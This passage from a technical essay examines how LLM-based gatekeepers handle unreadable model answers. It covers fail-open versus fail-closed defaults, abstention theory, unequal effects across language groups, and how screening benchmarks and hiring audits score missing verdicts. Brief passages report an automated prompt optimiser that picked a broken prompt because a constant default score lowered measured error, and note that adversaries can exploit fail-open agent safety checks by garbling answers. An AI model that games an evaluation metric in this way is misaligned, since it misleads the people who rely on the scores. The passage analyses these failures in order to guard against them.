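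Failing open would not treat the two groups equally either. The gatekeeper would accept 58.8% of A's items and 66.4% of B's, and it would let through 28.0% of B's unacceptable items, compared with 11.8% of A's. The share of accepted items that were acceptable would fall to 83.1% in group B, compared with 92.0% in group A. Someone who looked only at the accepted items might conclude that group B's work was worse.

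If most items are unacceptable, a total breakdown can lower the error rate. Suppose only 5% of items are acceptable. A gatekeeper that never produced a readable answer, and so rejected everything, would be right on 95% of them, while the working gatekeeper in the example is right on 90% of the items it can judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prototype in which a program automatically rewrote the prompt of a model that scored answers. The program replaced the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The model's output then lacked every field the parser expected, so the parser silently recorded a default score of 3 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the erratic 4s and 5s the model gave with its original prompt. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

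### Several calls for one item

Some systems split a judgement into several calls, for example one for each rule in a policy. If any call can reject the item and every call fails closed, the item can be accepted only if all the answers are readable. With seven calls and independent failures, the share of items rejected because of unreadable answers is 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2%, in group A and 1 − 0.80⁷, or 79.0%, in group B. Wrong verdicts would cause further rejections.

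Seven calls is a realistic number. Katzy and colleagues tested a design for judging code comments that divided 26 types of error into seven clusters and made a separate call for each. It agreed with human experts much less than their other designs did. They attribute this to the way it combined the calls, since an error in any one of them could lower the final rating. This was a rating task, not a gate, but the arithmetic is similar. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that three judges in sequence, each 85% accurate, have a 39% chance of making at least one error. None of the studies it reviewed had quantified this risk.

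The assumption that failures are independent is a strong one. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that when a model misreads a constraint early in a long answer, the parts that depend on that constraint tend to fail together. Separate calls about the same item can also fail together, because a difficulty such as an unusual language or an awkward table appears in every call.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a formula for calculating the effect on a series of checks that must all accept. It averages over items, each with its own chance of passing a check. The same formula can be applied to unreadable answers. If r is an item's chance of getting a readable answer, the share of items that survive seven calls is the average of r⁷. This is never less than the seventh power of the average r, because a few troublesome items account for many of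 the failures. The table shows the losses for three degrees of correlation between two calls on the same item. The middle row uses the type of distribution and the correlation from Han's main example, not a measurement of unreadable answers.

| Correlation | Items lost, group A | Items lost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent failures) | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.1% | 54.1% |
| 1 (the same items fail every time) | 2.0% | 20.0% |

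Correlation therefore reduces the total loss when every call must succeed, though group B still loses far more than group A. It increases the loss with retries, where a single success is enough. With a 20% unreadable rate and four attempts, the gatekeeper would lose 0.16% of items if the attempts were independent, 3.3% at a correlation of 0.3, and 20% if the same items failed every time. Some items fail repeatedly, as in the 24 unfinished runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Verma recorded.

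Correlation also weakens the case for adding more checks. In Han's example, half of the candidate answers are wrong, and each check catches 70% of the wrong ones. If five checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed all of them would be correct. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure falls to 95.3%, because later checks tend to miss the same errors as earlier ones. Checks may also systematically reject some good answers, such as valid but unidiomatic code. Under some conditions, adding checks then removes good answers faster than bad ones.

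People who apply to several places are more likely to be failed by every gatekeeper if the gatekeepers tend to fail on the same applications. Suppose an applicant from group B applies to ten employers, each with a gatekeeper that fails on 20% of the group's applications. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten gatekeepers fail is about one in ten million. If the employers all use the same model, prompt and parser, it could be as high as one in five. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, and warns that hiring systems may repeatedly screen out the same applicants.

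Bommasani and colleagues found correlated rejections in about four million job applications screened by one company, pymetrics. Its algorithms score how applicants play online games, so the data don't involve language models or unreadable answers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants had to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

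### When failing open is worse

Failing closed is the better default when a single bad item can do severe harm. If a gatekeeper decides whether an AI agent may delete files or send money, M can be so large that even a very high q doesn't justify letting an unchecked action through.

Failing closed also works better against adversaries such as spammers, who can garble the gatekeeper's answer on purpose. In the invented example, if the gate failed open, a sender who could do this every time could raise the chance of getting an unacceptable item accepted from about 10% to 100%. An operator who measured q before anyone found the trick would have no warning, because q falls only once people start using it.

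*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found fail-open handling of invalid answers in 30 of them. One system had a safety check that approved a proposed action if the model's answer was empty or unreadable. Later safeguards would have failed closed, but they weren't triggered because they received what looked like an ordinary approval. Most of the cases were less dangerous than this one, and Weng and colleagues judged 23 of the 146 gaps caused by fail-open handling to be technically exploitable. They advise developers to fail closed on every path.

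The argument for failing closed is much weaker for a filter that looks for useful training texts or a program that sorts conference papers for human reviewers, because a mediocre item that gets through does little damage and most people have no reason to garble the model's answer. Yet general-purpose guardrail software has to ship with a default before anyone knows what it will guard. According to Penserai's *LLM guardrails* documentation, the software denies an action when the model's answer does not parse, unless the operator changes the setting. According to Mend's *Error handling* documentation, the software by default lets a request continue when a check fails to run, and flags the failure.

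## What abstention theory says about declining to decide

Engineers studied classifiers that can decline to answer long before language models existed. In their theory, giving no verdict carries its own penalty, which must be weighed against the penalty for a wrong verdict. A gatekeeper that treats every unreadable answer as a rejection does not make that comparison.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1957, for machines that read characters, when a classifier should refuse to name a class. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, returned to the question for pattern recognition in general. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If the likeliest class has probability p, naming it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average cost of answering is 1 − p. Abstaining always costs d. The classifier should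 therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than d, or equivalently when

p < 1 − d.

For example, a conference might use a model to decide which submissions fit its subject. A wrong verdict creates 20 minutes of work for the organisers on average, and having a person check a paper takes 3 minutes. Then d is 3/20, or 0.15, and the model should abstain whenever its top probability is below 0.85. For a paper with a top probability of 0.95, a verdict creates 1 minute of work on average, which is less than a check takes. For one at 0.70, it creates 6 minutes, twice as much as a check. If a check took more than 10 minutes, the model should never abstain, because with two classes the top probability is always at least 0.5.

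Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the abstention rate. Suppose the organisers lower the threshold from 0.85 to 0.84. The additional papers that get a verdict each have about a 15.5% chance of a wrong one. If they make up 2% of all papers, the error rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding up such increases gives the total error rate without anyone checking a verdict.

All this assumes the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

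A gatekeeper may need two thresholds anyway, because its two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Let p now be the chance that an item is acceptable. As before, L is the cost of losing an acceptable item and M the cost of admitting an unacceptable one. Let H be the cost of having a person judge the item, and assume that the person is always right. Rejecting costs p × L on average and accepting costs (1 − p) × M, so asking a person is cheapest when

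H / L < p < 1 − H / M.

If L is 10, M is 20 and H is 2, the gatekeeper should ask a person about any item whose chance of being acceptable is between 0.2 and 0.9.

When the answer is unreadable, the operator has no estimate of p for that item and must instead use q, the share of acceptable items among all those with unreadable answers. If q is 0.6, the expected loss per item is 6 for failing closed, 8 for failing open, and 2 for asking a person. Under the same assumptions, failing closed has the lowest expected loss only if q is below 0.2.

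### Coverage and selective accuracy

Chow's rule requires a set penalty for abstaining, which operators often don't have. They can instead look at how accuracy changes as a classifier abstains more. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as two functions, one that gives an answer for each item and one that determines whether to release that answer. Coverage is the share of items for which the classifier releases an answer. Risk is the average loss on those items, so if each error counts as 1, selective accuracy is 1 minus the risk.

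Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 items, and its probabilities are accurate. It gives its chosen label a probability of 95% on 400 items, 85% on 300, 75% on 200 and 55% on 100. The table shows what happens as it abstains on more items, starting with the least certain.

| Answers released | Coverage | Correct answers | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 840 of 1,000 | 84.0% |
| 75% sure or more | 90% | 785 of 900 | 87.2% |
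| 85% sure or more | 70% | 635 of 700 | 90.7% |
| 95% sure | 40% | 380 of 400 | 95.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the accuracy-coverage curve. An operator can choose a point on it, such as the highest coverage that keeps accuracy above 90%.

Most selective classifiers use a confidence threshold, as in this example, but that isn't always the best method. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied classifiers that must never make an error, in problems where some perfect rule exists. The best strategy is to answer only when every candidate rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. If the number of candidate rules is finite, coverage approaches 100% as the examples accumulate. If it is infinite, this may not be guaranteed. Even for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, some distributions of data make the strategy abstain on everything.

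### How an unreadable answer differs from an abstention

An abstention and an unreadable answer both lower coverage, but an abstention is supposed to raise accuracy. In the table, abstaining on the 100 least certain items raises accuracy from 84.0% to 87.2%. If a parser lost 100 answers at random, coverage would fall to the same 90%, but accuracy on the rest would stay at about 84%. Even a model that is 99% sure of its verdict can make its answer unreadable by adding a remark after the closing bracket.

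If a model runs out of tokens on a hard question because it is unsure, as OLMo-3 32B may have done, the token limit acts as a crude form of abstention. But the limit can also cut off an answer for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as when the answer contains a long quotation in Burmese.

Abstention and failing closed also differ in how they handle declined cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on abstention, describes passing these cases to a human expert or a more powerful model, or collecting more data. The operator can estimate the resources this takes and choose a threshold accordingly. A gatekeeper that fails closed rejects the item without any of these steps.

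Rejecting every item whose verdict the parser can't read can make the whole system less accurate than the model. Suppose the model is right 84% of the time, 60% of the items are acceptable, and the parser loses 100 of the 1,000 answers at random. About 756 of the 900 readable verdicts are right. Rejecting the other 100 items is correct for about 40 of them, so the system's accuracy is about 79.6% instead of 84%.

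### Unequal effects on different groups

Even when a classifier abstains only because it is uncertain, some groups may benefit much less than others. The main evidence predates today's language models. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, on five datasets. In each dataset, an irrelevant feature often appears alongside the right answer, and models learn to rely on that feature.

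| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
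| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients who have no tube, which matters because their illness may still be undiagnosed.

Jones and colleagues grouped examples by their combination of label and misleading feature. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the classifier answers everything. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifier abstained more, but the worst group's accuracy fell on CelebA. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. This cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the next-worst group's by more than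 three quarters.

#### Why accuracy can fall

The margin, as Jones and colleagues define it, explains this. For a two-class problem, they measure confidence as ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class. Confidence is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 1.1 when p is 0.9. The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confidence threshold of 1 therefore removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1, and keeps both confident right answers and confident wrong ones.

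Close to zero, the model is nearly guessing, so right and wrong answers are about equally common. The first abstentions therefore remove about as many right answers as wrong ones. If they remove five of each from a group with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, accuracy rises from 90% to 94.4% (85 of 90). Removing the same number from a group with 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones lowers accuracy from 40% to 38.9% (35 of 90).

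Jones and colleagues proved that, as the threshold rises, accuracy keeps rising if it starts above 50% and keeps falling if it starts below. The proof assumes that the margins are symmetric around their mean and meet a further condition on their shape, which the normal distribution satisfies. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. Real margins are often lopsided, and on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device the worst group's accuracy first rose and then fell.

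#### A fair comparison

A group might gain less from abstention simply because it started with more errors. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a "group-agnostic reference". At each threshold, the reference keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the classifier, but chooses them at random, without regard to group.

Suppose a classifier is right about 810 of 900 items in a large group and 60 of 100 in a small one. At some threshold, it keeps 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones overall. The reference keeps those same shares in each group, so on average it leaves the small group with 48 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an accuracy of 70.6%. The real classifier might instead keep 42 right and 28 wrong answers in that group, so its accuracy there would still be 60%, even though its overall accuracy would match the reference's.

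In the experiments, the real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. They made too many confident errors there, which a threshold doesn't remove. Jones and colleagues also proved that a group with four times the error rate of the others can match the reference at every threshold only if borderline answers are at least four times as common in that group. The larger the initial gap, the harder it is to match the reference. The result assumes that all groups start with an accuracy above 50%.

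Training with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) helped. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can be low even when the error on a small group is high. Group DRO minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and much more similar margin distributions. The worst group's accuracy then rose as coverage fell, at about the same rate as in the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. However, the method requires group labels in the training data. A gatekeeper's operator could probably label the language of each item easily, but not the writer's dialect or background.

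#### Later tests

Jones and colleagues measured accuracy among the answers each group received, and left open whether it is fair for some groups to receive fewer answers. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines this for newer models that link images and text. It compares two measures of confidence on the Waterbirds dataset, with the threshold set so that the model answers for 80% of the photos. One measure is the margin, which is the model's preference for one class over the other, and the second is the top class's raw score. The margin produced gaps in coverage between groups 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as the raw score did. Swapping only a photo's background changed the margin. But the raw score increased overall error on Waterbirds and, on a second dataset, increased error in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points, so neither measure is safe to use everywhere.

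Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, chose confidence thresholds intended to keep language models' error rate on multiple-choice questions below 10%. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty can prevent such failures, but in a test without a change in the mix, they reduced the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 84.9% to 47.8%. The models were small, and the groups were levels of difficulty, not groups of people.

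*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) is more relevant to unequal treatment by language. It scores how often models abstain when they would be wrong and answer when they would be right, with separate scores for languages with a lot of training data and languages with little. Its method, which uses feedback in related languages, improved the scores for languages with little training data by up to 9.2%. However, these scores don't measure whether speakers of Bengali or Tamil receive fewer answers.

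### Models that abstain because the prompt lets them

The theory so far assumes that abstention follows uncertainty. But a language model often abstains by writing a word such as "unknown" or REVIEW, and the prompt can influence how often it does so. Ling, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, since revised to cover 2026 models). They gave three commercial models logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano fared worst, falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two sets of problems.

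The wording of the option hardly mattered. The models chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and one answer described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding the option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers. Relabelling the true-or-false options as A, B and C did not remove the effect, so the layout was not the cause.

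When Ling and colleagues reran the problems on which the models had abstained, without the extra option, the models got about 66% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing alone would score 50%. A model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would score about 67%. Under Chow's rule, a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain whenever the penalty for abstaining is less than 0.34 of the penalty for an error, so many of these abstentions may have been sensible.

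The models' reasoning is better evidence of a prompt effect. Ling and colleagues used a separate model to extract the conclusion from each chain of reasoning, and found that 40.6% of the abstentions followed reasoning that had reached the correct answer. When they asked the models to explain their abstentions, the explanations described the problem as unanswerable, rather than as one the model could not solve, at least 94.6% of the time. In the Gemma family, training to follow instructions increased these abstentions in the small models but made little difference in the largest ones.

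A high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model knows its limits. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that the models most likely to abstain on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the apparent benefit of training models to abstain comes largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain.

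PolicyGuard's REVIEW is a similar third option. Logic problems are very different from screening prompts, but an operator could run the same test by removing REVIEW and checking the verdicts that replace it. Even an unnecessary REVIEW is easier to handle than a garbled answer, because the software can recognise it and send the item to a person.

### Who bears the burden of abstention

Sending uncertain cases to a person can itself disadvantage some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem under UK law, with loans and predictions of reoffending as examples. It compares two ways of handling a prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In "selective abstention", the system withholds the prediction and a person decides without it. In "selective friction", the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

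Suppose a lender has sparse or unreliable credit histories for people from a minority group. Its model will be uncertain about them more often, so under selective abstention more of them go to manual review. They wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. So two applicants who are equally likely to repay may go through different procedures because the model had less data on one of them.

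Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, since uncertainty is only loosely connected to being in a protected group. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It covers a rule that applies to everyone but puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as reducing errors. But it would have to explain why it could not use a less discriminatory method, such as correcting the model's probabilities, setting thresholds for each group or showing the prediction with a warning.

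Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds because everyone goes through the same process and the person deciding still has the information in the prediction. It is unclear whether the warning improves decisions, since a loan officer may ignore it or treat it as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues cite a study in which most people who overruled an algorithm did no better than random, but those people were judges setting bail, not loan officers.

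An institution could also abuse abstention to disadvantage chosen groups. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for auditors to verify that an institution has not done so.

*Unequal Uncertainty* is about uncertain predictions, but much of its reasoning seems to apply to unreadable ones too. A rule that rejects every item with an unreadable answer applies to everyone, but if unreadable answers are more common for items in some languages, the rule may disadvantage people of particular national or ethnic origins. The harm is greater than in the lending example, where the applicant at least gets a decision from a person. Showing the prediction with a warning doesn't help when the software has no prediction to show, but a person could read the model's raw answer, which often contains a clear verdict.

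Public bodies in Britain must also look for such problems. Sargeant and colleagues describe a case in which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that it was. By the same reasoning, a public body might have to check whether its gatekeeper gives unreadable answers more often for some groups than for others, even if nobody has complained.

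## How test reports lose sight of unreadable answers

To check whether a gatekeeper treats groups unequally, an operator will probably test it on items that people have already judged and count how often its answers match their judgments. Some of the model's answers will be unreadable, and the operator has to decide how to record those items. One common choice removes the difference between the groups from the results.

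### Four ways to score the same test

The table shows four ways to score the invented example of groups A and B. As before, 60% of the items in each group are acceptable, and the parser fails on 2% of group A's items and 20% of group B's. Accuracy is the share of scored items with the right verdict, and recall is the share of acceptable items that the gatekeeper accepts.

| How the tester records an unreadable answer | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Recall, A | Recall, B |
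|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the item | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| As a rejection | 89.0% | 80.0% | 88.2% | 72.0% |
| As an error | 88.2% | 72.0% | 88.2% | 72.0% |
| As referred to a person | 89.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

Dropping the items with unreadable answers produces selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the remaining items only. It means little without coverage, the share of items that remain (98% for group A and 80% for group B). The 90% figures for group B would not change even if all its unreadable answers came from acceptable items.

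Dropping unreadable answers can also raise the score of a model that gives many of them. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 500 easy items and 60% of 500 hard ones, or 77.5% overall. If the parser can't read the answers to 400 of the hard items, chosen at random, and those items are dropped, accuracy on the remaining 600 is about 89%.

Recording an unreadable answer as a rejection matches what a gatekeeper that fails closed does with the item. But accuracy then counts as correct the 80 unacceptable items in group B that the gatekeeper rejected without a verdict. Recording an error instead means they no longer count as correct, which makes sense for comparing models, although the gate did stop those items.

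The last row counts a referred item as accepted, because it stays in the process until someone reads it. Group B has the higher recall in this row, since its unreadable items avoid the model's 10% chance of a wrong rejection. This recall figure is fair only if the operator has someone read the referred items. The burden is then the extra referrals, which are ten times as frequent per item for group B.

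### What studies of literature screening report

Researchers who write a systematic review try to find every study on a question. They first sort thousands of titles and abstracts into those worth reading in full and those to discard, and many now try language models for this step. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) examined how tests of these models measure success. They began with a benchmark in which Delgado-Chaves and colleagues ran 18 models on three biomedical reviews, and added 28 other papers.

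The benchmark dropped papers that a model failed to classify. Only three of the 29 studies reported how often they got a null or invalid outcome. Seven gave complete counts of right and wrong verdicts for relevant and irrelevant papers, and four more gave enough information to reconstruct them. Readers of the other 18 can't work out how a different scoring rule would have changed the results.

In the benchmark's first review, only 172 of 4,501 papers were relevant. The model gemma:7b found none of them but still had an accuracy of 96.17%, because so few papers were relevant, not because of dropping. A gatekeeper that rejected every paper by default would have scored 96.18%.

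Dropping unreadable answers did have a small effect of its own, putting gemma:7b ahead of mistral-nemo:12b in accuracy, though neither model found any relevant papers. The counts for gemma:7b cover 4,496 papers, five fewer than the full set. They include all 172 relevant papers, so the missing five must be irrelevant. If the benchmark had counted those five as referred to a person, gemma:7b's accuracy would have been 96.07%, just below mistral-nemo:12b's 96.11%.

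#### A measure that notices lost papers

Madeyski and colleagues recommend reporting "Lost Evidence", the share of relevant papers that the model rejects, which is 1 minus recall. In 46 of the benchmark's 54 combinations of model and review, the model lost more than half of the relevant papers. To rank models, they start from the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

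TP and FN are the numbers of relevant papers that the model accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of irrelevant papers that it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement with the human verdicts, and 0 means the model does no better than chance. Because MCC treats both kinds of error alike, Madeyski and colleagues propose a weighted version that multiplies TP and FN by a weight, normally 10, before applying the formula.

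They tried it on existing results from software engineering. The largest set, SESR-Eval, covers nine models and 24 reviews. The table shows three of the models on one review, in which 515 of the 9,695 papers were relevant. The last row shows the result of rejecting every paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Relevant papers lost | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 63.3% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
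| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 43.9% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 5.8% | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| (Rejecting everything) | 94.7% | 100% | undefined | undefined |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the nine models, but a completely broken gatekeeper that failed closed, rejecting every paper, would have been more accurate. GPT-4o lost far fewer relevant papers than Claude but passed 1,743 irrelevant ones to the researchers, compared with 213 for Claude.

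MCC and its weighted version ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews that allowed a comparison. The smaller reanalyses showed the same pattern. When Felizardo and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a review with two cut-offs, accuracy and MCC were higher with the stricter one, which lost 23.6% of the relevant papers instead of 13.5%. In one of the reviews that Syriani and colleagues used, a simple statistical classifier had a higher MCC than ChatGPT, even though it lost 40% of the relevant papers and ChatGPT lost 18%.

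The weight of 10 is a judgement, and Madeyski and colleagues say they have no independent rationale for it. But in the 12 SESR-Eval disagreements, the ranking changed at a median weight of about 2.7 and always below 7, so anyone who thinks losing a paper is at least seven times as bad as reading one needlessly would choose the same models as with a weight of 10.

Both versions of MCC are undefined when a model gives every paper the same verdict, because the formula divides by zero. This was the main reason 33 of the 216 SESR-Eval results had no MCC. Most of those came from Ministral 8B, which accepted almost everything. A gatekeeper that rejected everything would also have no MCC, so an average of MCC scores would leave it out even though it had failed completely.

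#### Referral and retries

When a model's answer about a paper is unreadable, Madeyski and colleagues recommend counting the paper as a positive that needs human review. Reviewers normally pass a doubtful paper on to the next round of screening, so the same should happen when a model fails to classify one. They also ask researchers to report the rate of null outcomes, whether from a model or network fault, along with the suspected cause and the rule for handling them. Their results table template includes a column for the rate.

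This rule suits literature screening, where people already read whatever gets through the first round. If a company tested a job-application filter this way and then ran it with a default of rejection, the test would include a safeguard missing from the filter applicants actually faced.

Testers can also retry when a verdict is missing. In three of the five reviews that Syriani and colleagues used, ChatGPT's first run ended in an API error (a failed request to the model's server) for 15, 5 and 4 papers, or 1.7% to 2.0%. The researchers resubmitted these papers and got a verdict on every one.

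Even such low rates can matter when acceptable items are rare. The review with 15 errors had 57 relevant papers among 875, and ChatGPT found 51 of them. If the errors occurred at random, they probably affected only one relevant paper. But if all 15 had been among the 51, recording them as rejections would have cut recall from 89% to 63%.

In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) ran newer models on SESR-Eval papers. When an answer broke the required format, their software automatically sent it back with an instruction to correct it. The average MCC was 0.365 for eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 0.347 for seven older ones. A gatekeeper that used the same models but rejected an item after one malformed answer could do worse than these figures suggest.

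### When researchers disclose what they left out

Dropping unreadable answers does less harm if the researchers say how many there were and where they came from. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models score answers from 1 to 10, with and without irrelevant cues such as a note that earlier reviewers disliked the answer. Between 0.9% and 2.6% of each model's outputs contained no usable score. Some read "Score: high", some contained a range such as 7–8, and others reached the token limit. The researchers logged these cases and excluded them.

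They argue that this did not bias their comparisons, because the failure rates were below 3% and the mix of causes was nearly the same with and without the cues. Each cause's share of the failures differed by no more than one percentage point. But the mix can stay the same while the failure rate changes. If the cues had raised the failure rate from 1% to 3% without changing the proportions of verbal scores and ranges, comparing the mix would not have revealed the increase.

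Missing scores could not account for the largest effect. A note about poor ratings from earlier reviewers lowered the average score from Llama 3.1 8B by 1.56 points. Suppose the model gave no usable score for 2.6% of the answers with the note and a different 2.6% of those without it, leaving 5.2% of the pairs incomplete. Even if the score in every one of those pairs would have risen by the maximum of 9 points, the average would still have fallen by about 1 point. But labeling an answer "GPT-4" had an effect of only 0.01 points on the same model's scores, and missing scores could easily produce an effect that small.

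Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, excluded a similar share overall, but the losses were very uneven across models. Twelve models solved mathematics problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 inspected each solution. Of 2,376 records, 60 (2.5%) had no usable result. In 43 of them, the inspector returned an unfilled JSON form, much like the empty answers that Katzy and colleagues found. The other 17 carried an error marker. Qwen2.5-32b lost 28 of its 198 records (14%), Neural-Chat-7b lost 13 and Yi-34b lost 10, while five models lost none.

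Beesetty gives the number of analysed records for each model, so readers can work out how much the exclusions might matter. Qwen2.5-32b solved 62 of the 170 remaining problems (36.5%), ahead of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at 34.3%. If its 28 missing records had counted as errors, it would have scored 31.3% and fallen behind. Most of the 60 failures were the inspector's, so counting them against Qwen would be unfair. But dropping them relies on the unchecked assumption that Qwen did as well on those problems as on the others.

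### What a log leaves out

Operators often evaluate a gatekeeper from its production log rather than from a separate test. If the software stores "reject" both when the model rejects an item and when the parser finds no verdict, the analyst can't tell the two cases apart. NVIDIA's helper function returns "harmful" in both cases, so it would produce such a log.

Suppose people later judge every item in the invented example. The analyst finds that the gatekeeper rejected 11.8% of the acceptable items from group A and 28.0% of those from group B, and reasonably concludes that the model is harsher on group B. Making the model more lenient towards that group would let in more unacceptable items and would not recover the 120 acceptable ones that the default rejected.

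A separate log value for "no verdict" would let the analyst apply any of the four scoring rules. Without it, the analyst needs the model's complete raw answers. The separate value would still not show how the rejected items would have turned out.

In Beesetty's study, native speakers checked the solutions, but some of their copies stopped at about 4,000 characters. In two cases, the reviewer reported that the model had given no final answer, while the inspector, which had the full text, found a correct one. One solution stopped mid-sentence after 28,176 characters, and nothing marked it as cut off. A log that shortens long answers can therefore make a readable answer look unreadable, and a truncated answer can look complete if the log doesn't record why the model stopped.

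### Small groups in large averages

Even a tester who records every default as a rejection may overlook the problem by reporting only one overall figure. In the invented example, recall across both groups is 86.7%, compared with 90% when the tester drops unreadable answers. This loss of about three points looks tolerable, but recall falls by 1.8 points in group A and by 18 points in group B. If group B had submitted 100 items instead of 1,000, overall recall would have been 88.0%, even though group B's recall would have been just as low.

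Reporting each group separately helps only if the test includes enough items from each. A random sample of 550 of the 11,000 items would contain about 50 from group B, and only about 10 of those would have unreadable answers.

Huotala and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they cut SESR-Eval to a twentieth of its size to save money. The smallest review had 69 papers, so a proportional sample would have kept three or four. They made each review's share of the sample proportional to the square root of its size, which gave the smallest review 19 papers and the largest, with 9,695, 225. The same method would take about 132 of the 550 items from group B. Such a sample overrepresents small groups, so its overall figure needs reweighting.

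### Who counts in a hiring audit

New York City prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out how to calculate the "impact ratio". The auditor works out a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate among the groups compared.

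For a tool that selects people, the rate is the number who move forward divided by the number who applied. Someone the tool rejected because of an unreadable answer still applied, so the rate includes every rejection made by default. If groups A and B were two of the rule's categories, the impact ratio would be 0.82, as calculated earlier. Leaving out people without a verdict would raise it to 1.00.

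The rule is less clear about tools that give scores, where the rate is the share of a category who "receive a score above the sample's median score". Suppose half of the scored people in each group are above the median. If people without a score count in the total, the rates are 49% and 40%, and the ratio is again 0.82. If they don't, both rates are 50% and the ratio is 1.00. The auditor must state how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown, but the audit requirements include no similar line for people without a score.

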